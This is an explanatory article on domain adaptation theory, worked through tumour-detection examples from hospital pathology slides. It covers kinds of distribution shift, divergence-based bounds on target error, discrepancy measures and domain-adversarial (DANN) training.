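# Domain-invariant representations and the limits of what they guarantee on a new domain

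## Labelled data in one domain, unlabelled data in another

Domain adaptation is the area of machine learning concerned with using a classifier in a different setting from the one its training data came from. The labelled training examples come from the source domain, and the classifier is meant for use in the target domain. In unsupervised domain adaptation, examples from the target domain are also available, but they are unlabelled. A common approach is to compute features that have the same distribution in both domains, called a domain-invariant representation, and to train a single classifier on them for use in both. The resulting classifier sometimes stays accurate in the target domain, but sometimes does worse there than one trained in the ordinary way. Much of the theory concerns when each outcome occurs.

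Tumour detection in microscope slides is a convenient example. A laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, dyes it (usually with haematoxylin and eosin, or H&E, which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink) and scans it. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) included Camelyon17-wilds in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts. It contains 455,954 small patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, each labelled for whether it contains tumour. They note that staining is probably the main difference between hospitals in data of this kind, though patients and imaging equipment also differ. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) adds surgical technique and laboratory protocol. These differences change the pixels without changing what a tumour is. Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning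 in Histopathology*, found that the internal features of tumour classifiers were sensitive to such changes, especially when training included no colour normalisation or augmentation.

The obvious remedy is to label slides from the new hospital, but labelling is expensive. As an example from another field, Wilson and Cook (2018) report in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* that labelling every pixel of one street photograph in the Cityscapes dataset took about an hour and a half. Unlabelled slides cost almost nothing by comparison, since the hospital scans them anyway.

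Let X be a patch and Y its label. The source domain has a joint distribution P_S(X, Y), and the target domain has a different one, P_T(X, Y). A developer has labelled pairs drawn from P_S but only inputs drawn from P_T(X). A representation g maps X to features Z, and a classifier h predicts a label from Z. The source error ε_S is the probability that h(g(X)) differs from Y on the source, and the target error ε_T is the same probability on the target. The developer can estimate ε_S from held-out labelled slides, but wants a low ε_T and has no target labels to measure it with.

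Koh and colleagues set a harder task on the hospital data. Their test hospital contributes nothing to training, not even unlabelled slides. This is domain generalisation, in which a model learns from several labelled domains and is then applied to one it has never seen. A developer with unlabelled slides from the target hospital can measure how they differ from the training slides, but one whose software will be sold to hospitals not yet signed up can only extrapolate from the variation among the hospitals it has. Zhao (2026) likewise notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that without a target sample a learner has to infer what is stable from the differences among its training domains.

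### Kinds of shift

Suppose a program has already reduced each patch to one feature, whether the cell nuclei look regular or irregular. Hospital A is the source and hospital B the target, with 1,000 patches each. Irregular nuclei appear in 350 of A's 500 tumour patches and in 50 of its 500 healthy ones. The best rule at A is to call a patch tumour when its nuclei are irregular. That rule misclassifies 150 tumour patches and 50 healthy ones, so ε_S is 20%.

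Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same:

| Nuclei | A: tumour | A: healthy | B: tumour | B: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 350 | 50 | 140 | 20 |
| Regular | 150 | 450 | 210 | 630 |

Irregular nuclei appear in 160 patches at B, compared with 400 at A, but seven in eight of those patches are tumour at both hospitals. This kind of difference usually comes from how the samples were selected. If A's staff picked slides for the collection because they looked suspicious, irregular nuclei would be over-represented there. The rule's target error is 23%.

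Under label shift, the class proportions P(Y) change and P(X | Y) stays the same:

| Nuclei | A: tumour | A: healthy | B: tumour | B: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 350 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Regular | 150 | 450 | 30 | 810 |

Only one patch in ten is tumour at B. Both kinds of tissue look as they did at A, with irregular nuclei in seven out of ten tumour patches and one out of ten healthy patches. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) gives a medical example in which two populations differ in how many people are sick, but temperature and heart rate among the sick are alike in both. The meaning of the feature does change here, since an irregular patch at B is tumour only 44% of the time, down from 87.5% at A. The rule's error still falls to 12%, because most patches at B are healthy and the rule makes fewer mistakes on those.

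Conditional shift is a change in the relation between features and labels themselves:

| Nuclei | A: tumour | A: healthy | B: tumour | B: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 350 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Regular | 150 | 450 | 150 | 450 |

Perhaps B's pathologists use a stricter definition of tumour and record as healthy some patches that A's would call tumour. The rule's error at B is then 35%. In *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, Kouw and Loog (2018) describe a similar case, in which the users of a prognosis system for flu patients later widen the definition of "complications". They call this concept shift and say that adapting to it is impossible without target labels.

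In practice, a developer has no labels from B. Without them, the covariate-shift and label-shift tables both reduce to the same data, 160 irregular patches and 840 regular ones.

If we assume covariate shift, we reweight A's labelled patches so that their mix of irregular and regular nuclei matches B's. Each irregular patch counts as 160/400 = 0.4 and each regular patch as 840/600 = 1.4, so the rule's mistakes come to 50 × 0.4 + 150 × 1.4 = 230, or 23%. If we assume label shift, we instead find the tumour share π that gives 16% irregular nuclei. Solving 0.7π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.16 gives π = 0.1. Each tumour patch then counts as 0.2 and each healthy one as 1.8, so the mistakes come to 50 × 1.8 + 150 × 0.2 = 120, or 12%. Each calculation is correct if its assumption holds, but we can't tell from the unlabelled patches which assumption does.

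*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) builds a continuous version of this example from two bell curves. It concludes that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable exactly when the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumed kind of shift together leave only one possible P_T(Y | X). Under covariate shift, the source determines P_T(Y | X) directly where it covers the target. Under label shift, P_T(Y | X) is determined through the equation for π, which has a single solution only because tumour and healthy tissue differ in how often their nuclei are irregular. A similar condition, linear independence of the classes' feature distributions, appears in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025), which treats a wider family of shifts.

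So the choice of assumption has to come from outside the data. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, state that nobody can verify covariate shift or label shift without target labels, and that every adaptive classifier fails badly on some problem. Knowledge of how the data arose can still make one assumption far more believable than another. For example, one can suspect without a statistical test that a hospital serving a screening programme will have fewer tumours per slide than a cancer centre.

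Two real hospitals are also likely to differ in several of these ways at once. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, pools tissue from more than 140 institutions, and each of its site codes stands for one institution paired with one cancer type (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, 2026). Moving from one code to another can therefore change both the stain and the mix of diagnoses. The class mix varies less in Camelyon17-wilds than in practice, because Koh and colleagues balanced the classes in both the training and test sets.

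### How far apart two distributions are

A divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The easiest one to picture is total variation, which is the largest gap, over all possible collections of patches, between how often the two hospitals produce a patch in that collection. In symbols, TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|, where P and Q are the hospitals' input distributions and S is a collection of patches. In the covariate-shift table, the gap is largest for "irregular nuclei", which make up 40% of patches at hospital A and 16% at hospital B, so the total variation is 0.24.

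The total variation (TV) also determines how accurately someone can guess which hospital a patch came from, if the patch is drawn from A or B with equal probability. The best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 62% here. This probability rises from 50%, which is chance, when TV is zero to 100% when TV is one.

Features from real pathology models are nearer the upper end. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong et al., 2025) tested ten large pretrained models and found that all encoded the medical centre strongly. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises that work, a predictor could identify the centre from the features with 93–99% accuracy for all but one model. For two equally common hospitals, 93% accuracy would imply a total variation of at least 0.86.

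However, a large divergence between inputs does not necessarily mean a large error. In the label-shift table, the total variation between inputs is also 0.24, but the rule did better at B than at A. In the conditional-shift table, the input distributions are identical, so the total variation is zero, yet the error rose by 15 points. The total variation between the full joint distributions of inputs and labels does limit the change in error, because "the prediction is wrong" is one of the events whose probabilities it compares. Computing it requires target labels.

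Total variation is also a demanding measure, because it compares the two domains on every set of inputs, however intricate. The HΔH-divergence, which appears in the standard upper bound on target error, compares them only on the sets of inputs where two classifiers from a chosen class disagree.

### Stain colour and cell shape

The case for invariance is easiest to see with a second feature. Each patch now has a stain colour, dark or pale, as well as a cell shape, regular or irregular. The laboratory at A happened to process most tumour slides in a batch that came out dark, whereas B stains all its slides dark.

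| Patch | A: tumour | A: healthy | B: tumour | B: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, irregular | 315 | 5 | 350 | 50 |
| Dark, regular | 135 | 45 | 150 | 450 |
| Pale, irregular | 35 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Pale, regular | 15 | 405 | 0 | 0 |

A classifier trained source-only, meaning in the ordinary way on A's labels, will rely on colour because it predicts those labels better than shape does. The most accurate rule at A labels every dark patch tumour and every pale patch healthy, whatever the shape, and makes 100 mistakes, an error of 10%. At B the same rule labels every patch tumour and is wrong on all 500 healthy patches.

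If g discards colour and keeps shape, Z is either "regular" or "irregular". Irregular shapes make up 40% of the patches at both hospitals, so P(Z) is equal and the total variation drops from 0.5 to zero. P(Y | Z) is equal too, since seven in eight irregular patches and one in four regular patches are tumour at both hospitals. The rule "irregular means tumour" has an error of 20% at each. Dropping colour therefore raises the source error from 10% to 20% and lowers the target error from 50% to 20%.

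It works because the target error ε_T is the sum, over feature values z, of P_T(z) × P_T(Y ≠ h(z) | z), and if both factors are the same in the source, then ε_T = ε_S.

But a developer at A can check only one of those factors, P(Z), by counting shapes in B's unlabelled patches. The developer can also see that B has no pale patches, which is a good reason to distrust colour and would not be available in domain generalisation with a single training hospital. Checking that P(Y | Z) matches requires B's labels, which the table includes but the developer doesn't have, so the developer can only assume it. In the conditional-shift table, B has the same shape counts, 400 irregular and 600 regular, and the classifier is the same, but the error is 35%. When P(Z) is equal, the two errors can differ by as much as the average change in P(Y | Z), weighted by how common each feature value is. In that table,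 P(Y | Z) changes by 0.375 on 40% of the patches, which accounts for the full 15-point difference.

Researchers have long known about the gap between these two equalities. *Information-Theoretical Learning of Discriminative Clusters for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2012) calls it a possible fallacy to expect that making the marginal distributions similar will bring the posteriors, P(Y | Z), closer together. In their 2019 review, Kouw and Loog illustrate alignment with heart patients in Budapest and Long Beach, where the Californians are older on average. Shifting the Hungarian ages upwards makes the two groups overlap, but the overlap is no evidence that a Hungarian patient has the same heart risk as the older Californian he now matches. Kouw and Loog add that in high dimensions many transformations will align the inputs without aligning the labels.

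Choosing g is even harder with real patches, because colour and shape are not given as separate columns and the network has to construct Z from pixels. Colour is also only partly a nuisance, since the dyes are there to make tissue types visible. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* warns that stain normalisation methods may suppress colour information that matters for diagnosis.

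Occasionally the design of a dataset supplies the missing equality. PLISM, which that work uses for training, contains 46 types of human tissue under every combination of 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. For a given stain, all seven scanners image the same slice, so the correct label is the same for each scanner. Different stains are applied to neighbouring slices from the same block of tissue, which is nearly as good. Images from two hospitals with different patients can't be paired in this way.

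## Upper bounds on target error

How much worse can a classifier do in the target domain than in the source? The average change in P(Y | Z) limits the difference only when P(Z) is the same in both domains. If P(Z) differs too, we can add the total variation between the two feature distributions to cover it. For a classifier h working on features Z, this gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + TV + average change in P(Y | Z),

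where the average is over the feature values of either domain.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a slightly looser version of this inequality, with twice the total variation, and give two reasons to replace it. First, nobody can estimate total variation reliably from samples of arbitrary distributions. No two scanned patches are identical in every pixel, so the set of all patches in the first sample contains all of that sample and none of the other. The measured total variation is then 1, even between two samples from the same hospital. Second, total variation counts sets that make no difference to any classifier the developer might use.

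### The classical bound

Both problems ease if we fix a class H of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on the features, and compare the domains only on sets that H can pick out. The H-divergence is twice the largest gap, over classifiers in H, between how often a classifier predicts "tumour" on the source and on the target:

d_H = 2 max over h of |P_S(h(Z) = 1) − P_T(h(Z) = 1)|

The HΔH-divergence makes the same comparison for pairs of classifiers, and looks at how often they disagree:

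d_HΔH = 2 max over h, h′ of |P_S(h(Z) ≠ h′(Z)) − P_T(h(Z) ≠ h′(Z))|

Suppose each classifier in H labels a patch as tumour when its nuclei are larger than some cut-off. Classifiers with cut-offs of 8 and 10 micrometres disagree on nuclei between those sizes, so the HΔH-divergence depends on how common each such size range is at the two hospitals. Both divergences range from 0 to 2. Many authors omit the factor of two, which also removes the factor of one half from the bound.

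The last ingredient is the best joint error λ*. Let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source and target error, and let λ* be that sum, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). It is small only if a single classifier in H works well in both domains. The bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ*

and it holds for every h in H. The proof needs only one fact about disagreement. If h is wrong about a patch, then either h* is wrong about it too, or h and h* disagree. The probability that h is wrong is therefore at most the probability that h* is wrong plus the probability that they disagree. This is a triangle inequality, with error rates as the distances. Write ε_S(h, h*) and ε_T(h, h*) for the rates at which h and h* disagree in each domain.

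1. On the target, the triangle inequality gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
2. The disagreement rate of any pair in H changes between domains by at most ½ d_HΔH, by definition. So ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH.
3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).
4. Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ*.

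We can check the result on the hospital tables. If H contains every possible rule on the listed features, half the HΔH-divergence is the total variation distance.

| Data and features | Rule | ε_S | ½ d_HΔH | λ* | Bound | Actual ε_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain table, colour and shape | Dark means tumour | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Stain table, shape only | Irregular means tumour | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
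| Conditional-shift table, shape only | Irregular means tumour | 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Dropping colour lowers the bound from 0.99 to 0.60, so the bound moves in the same direction as the actual error. But every figure in the "Bound" column is far too high, mostly because of λ*. Shape predicts tumours imperfectly, and λ* counts the best rule's mistakes twice, once per hospital, on top of the source error. Even if hospital B were an exact copy of A, the bound for the shape rule would be 0.60, three times the actual error, a defect the total-variation bound does not have. Feng and Tian (2024) point out the same factor of three in *Lecture 2* of a course on transfer learning.

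### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

A developer can estimate two of the three terms, the source error and the divergence. Held-out labelled slides give the source error. To estimate the divergence, the developer trains a second classifier on equal numbers of unlabelled patches from both hospitals to predict which hospital each patch came from.

Let e be the error of this domain classifier. It flags some patches as coming from the target, and its two kinds of mistake are flagging source patches and missing target patches. Since e is the average of those two rates, the share of target patches it flags exceeds the share of source patches it flags by 1 − 2e. The H-divergence is twice the largest gap of this kind, so the best domain classifier in H gives

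d_H = 2(1 − 2e).

In practice, people train a domain classifier in the usual way and use its error rate, e, to compute the proxy distance, or proxy A-distance. This distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (e = 0.5) and 2 when it makes no mistakes (e = 0).

Suppose the source error is 0.05, the domain classifier's error is 0.45 and λ* is 0.02. The proxy distance is 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, half of it is 0.1, and the limit on target error is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17. If the domain classifier were 93% accurate, as mentioned earlier for pathology features, half the proxy distance would be 0.86 and the limit would be 0.05 + 0.86 + 0.02 = 0.93, which is of almost no use to the developer.

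However, 0.17 is a valid upper bound only if half the HΔH-divergence is at most 0.10, and the proxy can't establish that. The proxy is based on the sets that single classifiers in H pick out, whereas the proof needs the sets on which pairs of classifiers disagree. The resulting divergences can differ by the maximum possible amount. For example, suppose that H contains only rules that use one feature, and that irregular patches are tumour at both hospitals. Half the patches at each hospital are dark and half are irregular, but the dark patches are the irregular ones at A and the regular ones at B.

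No rule in H can tell these hospitals apart, because half the patches at each are dark and half are irregular. The domain classifier's error is therefore 0.5, and the proxy distance is zero. The colour rule, "dark means tumour", makes no mistakes at A, and λ* is zero because the shape rule is always right at both hospitals. If the proxy replaces the divergence, the bound on the colour rule's target error is zero, but the rule is wrong on every patch at B. The HΔH-divergence does reflect the change, because the colour and shape rules never disagree at A and always disagree at B, which makes half the divergence 1.

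The same example contradicts the first published form of the theorem. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) stated the bound with the H-divergence, without a factor of one half. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007) restated it "with a small correction", using pairs of classifiers and a factor of one half. The 2010 paper has the corrected form.

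A second gap arises because finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable in general. A developer instead minimises a smoother loss, and the resulting domain classifier may not be the best in its class. If it isn't, its error is too high and the proxy is too low. As Ben-David and colleagues explain, their estimate is a lower bound on the H-divergence, which is itself a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence, but the theorem requires an upper bound. A domain classifier that succeeds is therefore good evidence that the domains differ, but one that fails is much weaker evidence that they are alike, since a richer or better-trained classifier might have succeeded.

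### Part-of-speech tagging and product reviews

The 2006 paper tested whether the two measurable terms are informative about target error. The task was part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, verb and so on). The source was financial news from the *Wall Street Journal*, with 100 labelled sentences (about 2,500 words). The target was biomedical abstracts from the MEDLINE database, with no labels for training. The paper estimated the proxy distance using 500,000 unlabelled words from each domain.

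Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three sets of features. The first was the original set of about three million yes-or-no features describing a word and its context. The second was a random projection to 200 features, each a randomly weighted sum of the original ones. The third came from structural correspondence learning, which starts from "pivot" features that are frequent in both domains. It describes every other feature by how often it occurs with the pivots, then compresses the result to 200 dimensions. Words with similar grammatical roles in the two domains should then get similar features.

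| Features | Training loss on source | Proxy distance | Tagging error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random projection shows why a small divergence is not enough for low target error. Its proxy distance is almost the same as that of structural correspondence learning, and in both cases a domain classifier would be wrong about 44% of the time. But the random projection destroyed most of the information about grammar, so the tagger fitted the source badly and did far worse on the target. Structural correspondence learning kept both source error and divergence low and had the lowest target error, as the theory suggests.

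On the original features, the domain classifier was wrong only about 5% of the time, so half the proxy distance is 0.90, much larger than the tagger's actual error of 25.3%. Removing almost all of the measured divergence lowered that error by less than four points. The comparison covered only three representations on one pair of domains, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

In a second experiment, Blitzer and colleagues varied the source domain while classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target. They estimated each source's distance from clothing on a scale from 0 to 1, using a domain classifier's loss in place of its error rate. The distances were 0.780 for books, 0.715 for DVDs, 0.447 for electronics and 0.336 for kitchen appliances. The more distant sources led to higher error on clothing. The distances were again useful for ranking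 sources but too large to give a useful bound on error, since those for books and DVDs alone put the bound above 0.5, the error rate expected from random guessing.

The same theory also covers developers who have some target labels, and it shows when they should stop using source data. For a distance of 0.715 and a linear classifier on 1,600 word features, Ben-David and colleagues calculate that source reviews no longer help once there are about 3,130 labelled target reviews, however many source reviews are available. At that point, the bias source reviews introduce outweighs the benefit of the extra data. The calculation ignores λ* because one classifier probably works well for all products, since a word like "excellent" is praise for both a toaster and a novel.

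### Allowances for finite samples

So far the bound has used exact probabilities, but a developer has samples. The corrections depend on the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 200 features it is 201. Write V for the VC dimension and m′ for the number of unlabelled examples from each domain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value of ½ d_HΔH exceeds the value in the sample by no more than

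4 √[(2V ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′].

The 2V is there because disagreements between pairs form a richer class than H itself. If the developer estimates the source error from the m labelled training examples, the 2006 paper adds a further allowance of

√[(4/m)(V ln(2em/V) + ln(4/δ))],

where e is now the base of natural logarithms.

Both allowances shrink slowly as the samples grow. In the tagging experiment, V is 201, m′ is 500,000 and m is 2,500. At 95% confidence, the first allowance is about 0.42 and the second about 1.17. The second alone exceeds the maximum possible error rate of 1, so the rigorous version of the bound guarantees nothing, even without the divergence or λ*.

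The second allowance is large because it has to hold for every classifier in H at once. It can be avoided by testing one finished classifier on 1,000 held-out labelled examples, which would estimate its source error to within about four percentage points. This does not work for the divergence, which is a maximum over the whole class. A large neural network has a far higher VC dimension than 201, and Zhao notes more generally that bounds of this type can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly.

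Blitzer and colleagues said that comparing their theorem with test error was not practical, because λ* is unknown, the divergence is intractable and the VC dimension is too large to be useful. The experiments above replace each of these quantities with something simpler. They support the idea that source error and domain distance matter, but they do not guarantee any particular error rate.

### Later versions of the divergence term

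Later work keeps the structure of the proof and changes how it measures the difference between domains. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended it beyond right-or-wrong predictions. Their discrepancy distance is the largest change, over pairs of predictors in H, in the average loss of one measured against the other:

disc = max over h, h′ of |E_S[L(h, h′)] − E_T[L(h, h′)]|

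For classification, with a loss of 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, the discrepancy distance is half the HΔH-divergence. It also works for regression. If a model predicts a tumour's diameter, for example, the loss L can be the absolute difference between two predictions. The bounds use Rademacher complexity instead of VC dimension. Rademacher complexity measures how well the hypothesis class can fit random labels on the observed sample, and it often gives a smaller allowance for sampling error.

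Mansour and colleagues changed the remaining terms too. Let h_S be the best classifier in H for the source and h_T the best for the target. Their bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + ε_S(h, h_S) + disc + ε_S(h_S, h_T).

For cell shape in the stain table, h, h_S and h_T are all the same rule, so the bound is 0.20 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.20, which equals the actual error. The classical bound gave 0.60. Neither bound is always smaller, but this one tends to be smaller when the best classifiers for the two domains are similar and neither is very accurate. Two of its terms, ε_T(h_T) and the disagreement between h_S and h_T, still depend on target labels.

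They also used the discrepancy to reweight the source examples, choosing the weights that minimize it. Reweighting can't help where there are no source examples. If 10% of the target patches lie in a region with no source patches, and some pair in H disagrees on that region, the discrepancy is at least 0.10 for any choice of weights.

The bound can also be tightened because its proof needs only one pair of classifiers, the trained classifier h and the unknown h*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, therefore fix h and search only over the second classifier. The resulting measure is never larger than half the HΔH-divergence, and it is easier to compute because a single auxiliary network can do the search.

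The full version, the margin disparity discrepancy, applies to networks that give each class a score. It uses a margin loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a correct prediction whose score leads by at least a chosen margin ρ, and between 0 and 1 for a correct prediction with a narrower lead. A larger margin shrinks the finite-sample allowances, which are proportional to 1/ρ, but makes the loss harder to keep low.

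Even this smaller term can be uninformative. On Office-31, a collection of photographs of office objects, Zhang and colleagues trained the auxiliary classifier without training the features against it. The discrepancy between photographs from a digital SLR camera and product pictures from Amazon soon reached 1, its maximum, so a bound containing that term cannot rule out any target error rate. Yet an ordinary network with no alignment classified 62.5% of the Amazon pictures correctly across 31 object categories.

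*f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (Acuna, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addresses a mismatch between theory and practice in DANN and similar methods. These methods are motivated by the HΔH-divergence, but training against a domain classifier with the usual loss reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is an f-divergence, as are total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each f-divergence takes the ratio of the source density to the target density at each point, applies a convex function φ that is zero when the ratio is 1, and averages the result over the target.

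An f-divergence can also be written as the largest value of E_S[t] − E_T[φ*(t)] over all functions t, where φ* is the conjugate of φ. Acuna and colleagues restrict t to the loss between the trained classifier h and another classifier in H. The resulting discrepancy can be estimated from samples and is never larger than the full f-divergence. Their bound has the usual three terms: source error, this discrepancy and λ*. When the f-divergence is total variation, the bound recovers the classical kind of result.

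Some bounds go further and use local discrepancies, which can be smaller because they compare the domains over only part of the class. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) argues that nobody can estimate these local quantities in standard domain adaptation, and that the resulting bounds are therefore of no use to an algorithm.

### The term that needs target labels

None of these refinements removes the need to know something about target labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 groups of published bounds and marks 16 of them as containing a term that nobody can estimate. The bounds of Ben-David, Mansour and Zhang are all among the 16.

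Source labels give a lower bound on λ*, which can't be smaller than the lowest source error in H, but they give no upper bound. Ben-David and colleagues contrast this with ordinary learning, where a class that is too simple for the task produces high training error. In domain adaptation, a labelling rule can match some classifier in H perfectly on the source and still be far from every classifier in H on the target. They thought such cases would not arise in realistic problems if H was rich enough, but the theorem does not establish this. Measuring λ* directly would take enough target labels to make adaptation unnecessary, as the 2010 paper acknowledges.

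The last two rows of the hospital table have the same source error and divergence but different values of λ*, 0.40 and 0.55. Blitzer and colleagues mention an extreme case in which the target labels are the opposite of the source labels. If the inputs are distributed identically and a classifier is perfect on the source, the source error and the divergence are both zero, but the classifier is wrong on every target example. Any classifier that labels an input correctly in one domain labels it incorrectly in the other, so λ* is 1 and the bound still holds.

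A small sum of the first two terms therefore does not guarantee a small target error. Acuna and colleagues make the same point about learned features, noting that λ* must be small even when the two feature distributions are equal.

Choosing the representation by looking at these terms creates a further problem, because the bound holds for a fixed g. λ* is the best joint error of classifiers that see only g(X), so it can change with g. If H contains every possible rule on the features, discarding information can never lower λ* and may raise it. In the stain table, discarding colour raised it only from 0.39 to 0.40. A g that maps every patch to the same value has a divergence of zero, but with balanced classes λ* is 1. A developer would notice this because the source error would also rise to 50%. But training that aligns features while keeping the source error low can raise λ* without the developer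 seeing any sign of it in the source error.

If we treat the whole network, g and h together, as a single classifier on the raw inputs, the architecture and the two domains fix both λ* and the HΔH-divergence, which is a maximum over every pair of networks with that architecture. Training then can't raise λ*, but aligning the features no longer lowers the bound.

In the worked example with a limit of 0.17, the source error of 0.05 and the domain-classifier error of 0.45 are measured, but the λ* of 0.02 is an assumption. If λ* were 0.50, both measurements could have been the same, and the limit would be 0.65.

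## Training networks to produce the same features in both domains

Alignment methods train a network to classify labelled source examples correctly while giving source and target examples similar features. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write the objective that many of these methods share as

minimise over g and h: source loss of h(g(X)) + α · d(P_S(Z), P_T(Z)).

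Here d is a distance between the two feature distributions, and α is the weight on that distance. Many papers call this weight λ, but it is unrelated to the best joint error λ*. The source loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training uses it instead of the source error because the number of mistakes does not change smoothly with the network's weights.

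The objective covers the two terms of the classical bound that a developer can estimate, but not λ*, which may rise during training. When α is zero, the objective reduces to source-only training. The methods differ mainly in their choice of d.

### One training step of DANN

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) measures d with a domain classifier, as the proxy distance does, but trains the classifier together with the features instead of afterwards. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the training procedure for deep networks, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) added more theory and experiments.

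The network has three parts. The feature extractor is g and the label head is h. The domain head takes the same features and estimates the probability that they came from the target. With hospital patches, one training step goes as follows:

1. The developer draws 64 patches from each hospital, and the feature extractor turns each patch into a feature vector.
2. The label head predicts tumour or healthy for the 64 source patches. Comparing its predictions with the true labels gives the label loss L_y. The target patches have no labels, so they contribute nothing to it.
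3. The domain head predicts the hospital for all 128 patches, which gives the domain loss L_d.
4. Backpropagation works out how each loss would change if each weight in the network rose slightly. The label head's weights move to lower L_y, and the domain head's weights move to lower L_d. The feature extractor's weights move to lower L_y and to raise L_d.

For a weight θ in the feature extractor and a learning rate μ, the update is

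θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − α ∂L_d/∂θ).

Suppose L_y rises at a rate of 0.3 as θ increases, L_d rises at a rate of 0.5, μ is 0.1 and α is 1. Ordinary training on both losses adds the rates and changes θ by −0.1 × 0.8 = −0.08. This lowers both losses, so the hospitals become easier to tell apart. DANN instead subtracts the second rate from the first and changes θ by −0.1 × (0.3 − 0.5) = +0.02. The domain loss then rises by about 0.010 and the label loss by about 0.006.

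Standard software only adds gradients, so Ganin and Lempitsky put a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain head. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −α on the backward pass, before it reaches the extractor. The domain head comes after this layer, so its own gradient keeps the normal sign and it keeps learning to separate the hospitals.

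The domain head's gradients are mostly noise at the start of training, so Ganin and Lempitsky raise α gradually from 0 towards 1. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. After training, the developer discards the domain head and applies the other two parts to target patches.

### The min-max game

The domain head minimises L_d while the extractor maximises it, which makes training a min-max game. Its equilibrium is a saddle point, where no part of the network can improve its objective by changing only its own weights. Generative adversarial networks have the same structure. Wilson and Cook describe how one network produces synthetic images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

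For fixed features and equal numbers of source and target patches, the best possible domain head gives feature value z a target probability of P_T(z) / (P_S(z) + P_T(z)). If the two feature distributions are equal, this probability is 0.5 everywhere, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, per patch. The extractor can't gain by making the domain head wrong more than half the time, because the domain head could then reverse its predictions.

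The stain table shows how the game can select features. Suppose g can keep colour, shape, both or neither, and each head is the best possible for the features kept. As in Ganin and colleagues' work, L_d is the average loss on source patches plus the average loss on target patches. The network minimises L_y − αL_d.

| Features kept | L_y | L_d | Objective, α = 0.25 | Objective, α = 1 | Target error |
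|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 0.247 | 0.916 | 0.018 | −0.669 | 50% |
| Colour | 0.325 | 0.955 | 0.086 | −0.630 | 50% |
| Shape | 0.488 | 1.386 | 0.142 | −0.898 | 20% |
| Neither | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.347 | −0.693 | 50% |

With α = 0.25, the objective is lowest when g keeps both features, and the target error stays at 50%. With α = 1, it is lowest when g keeps only shape, and the target error falls to 20%. The minimum switches between the two at about α = 0.51. A developer can compute every column of the table except the last and cannot tell from those columns which α is better. Choosing by source loss would favour the smaller one.

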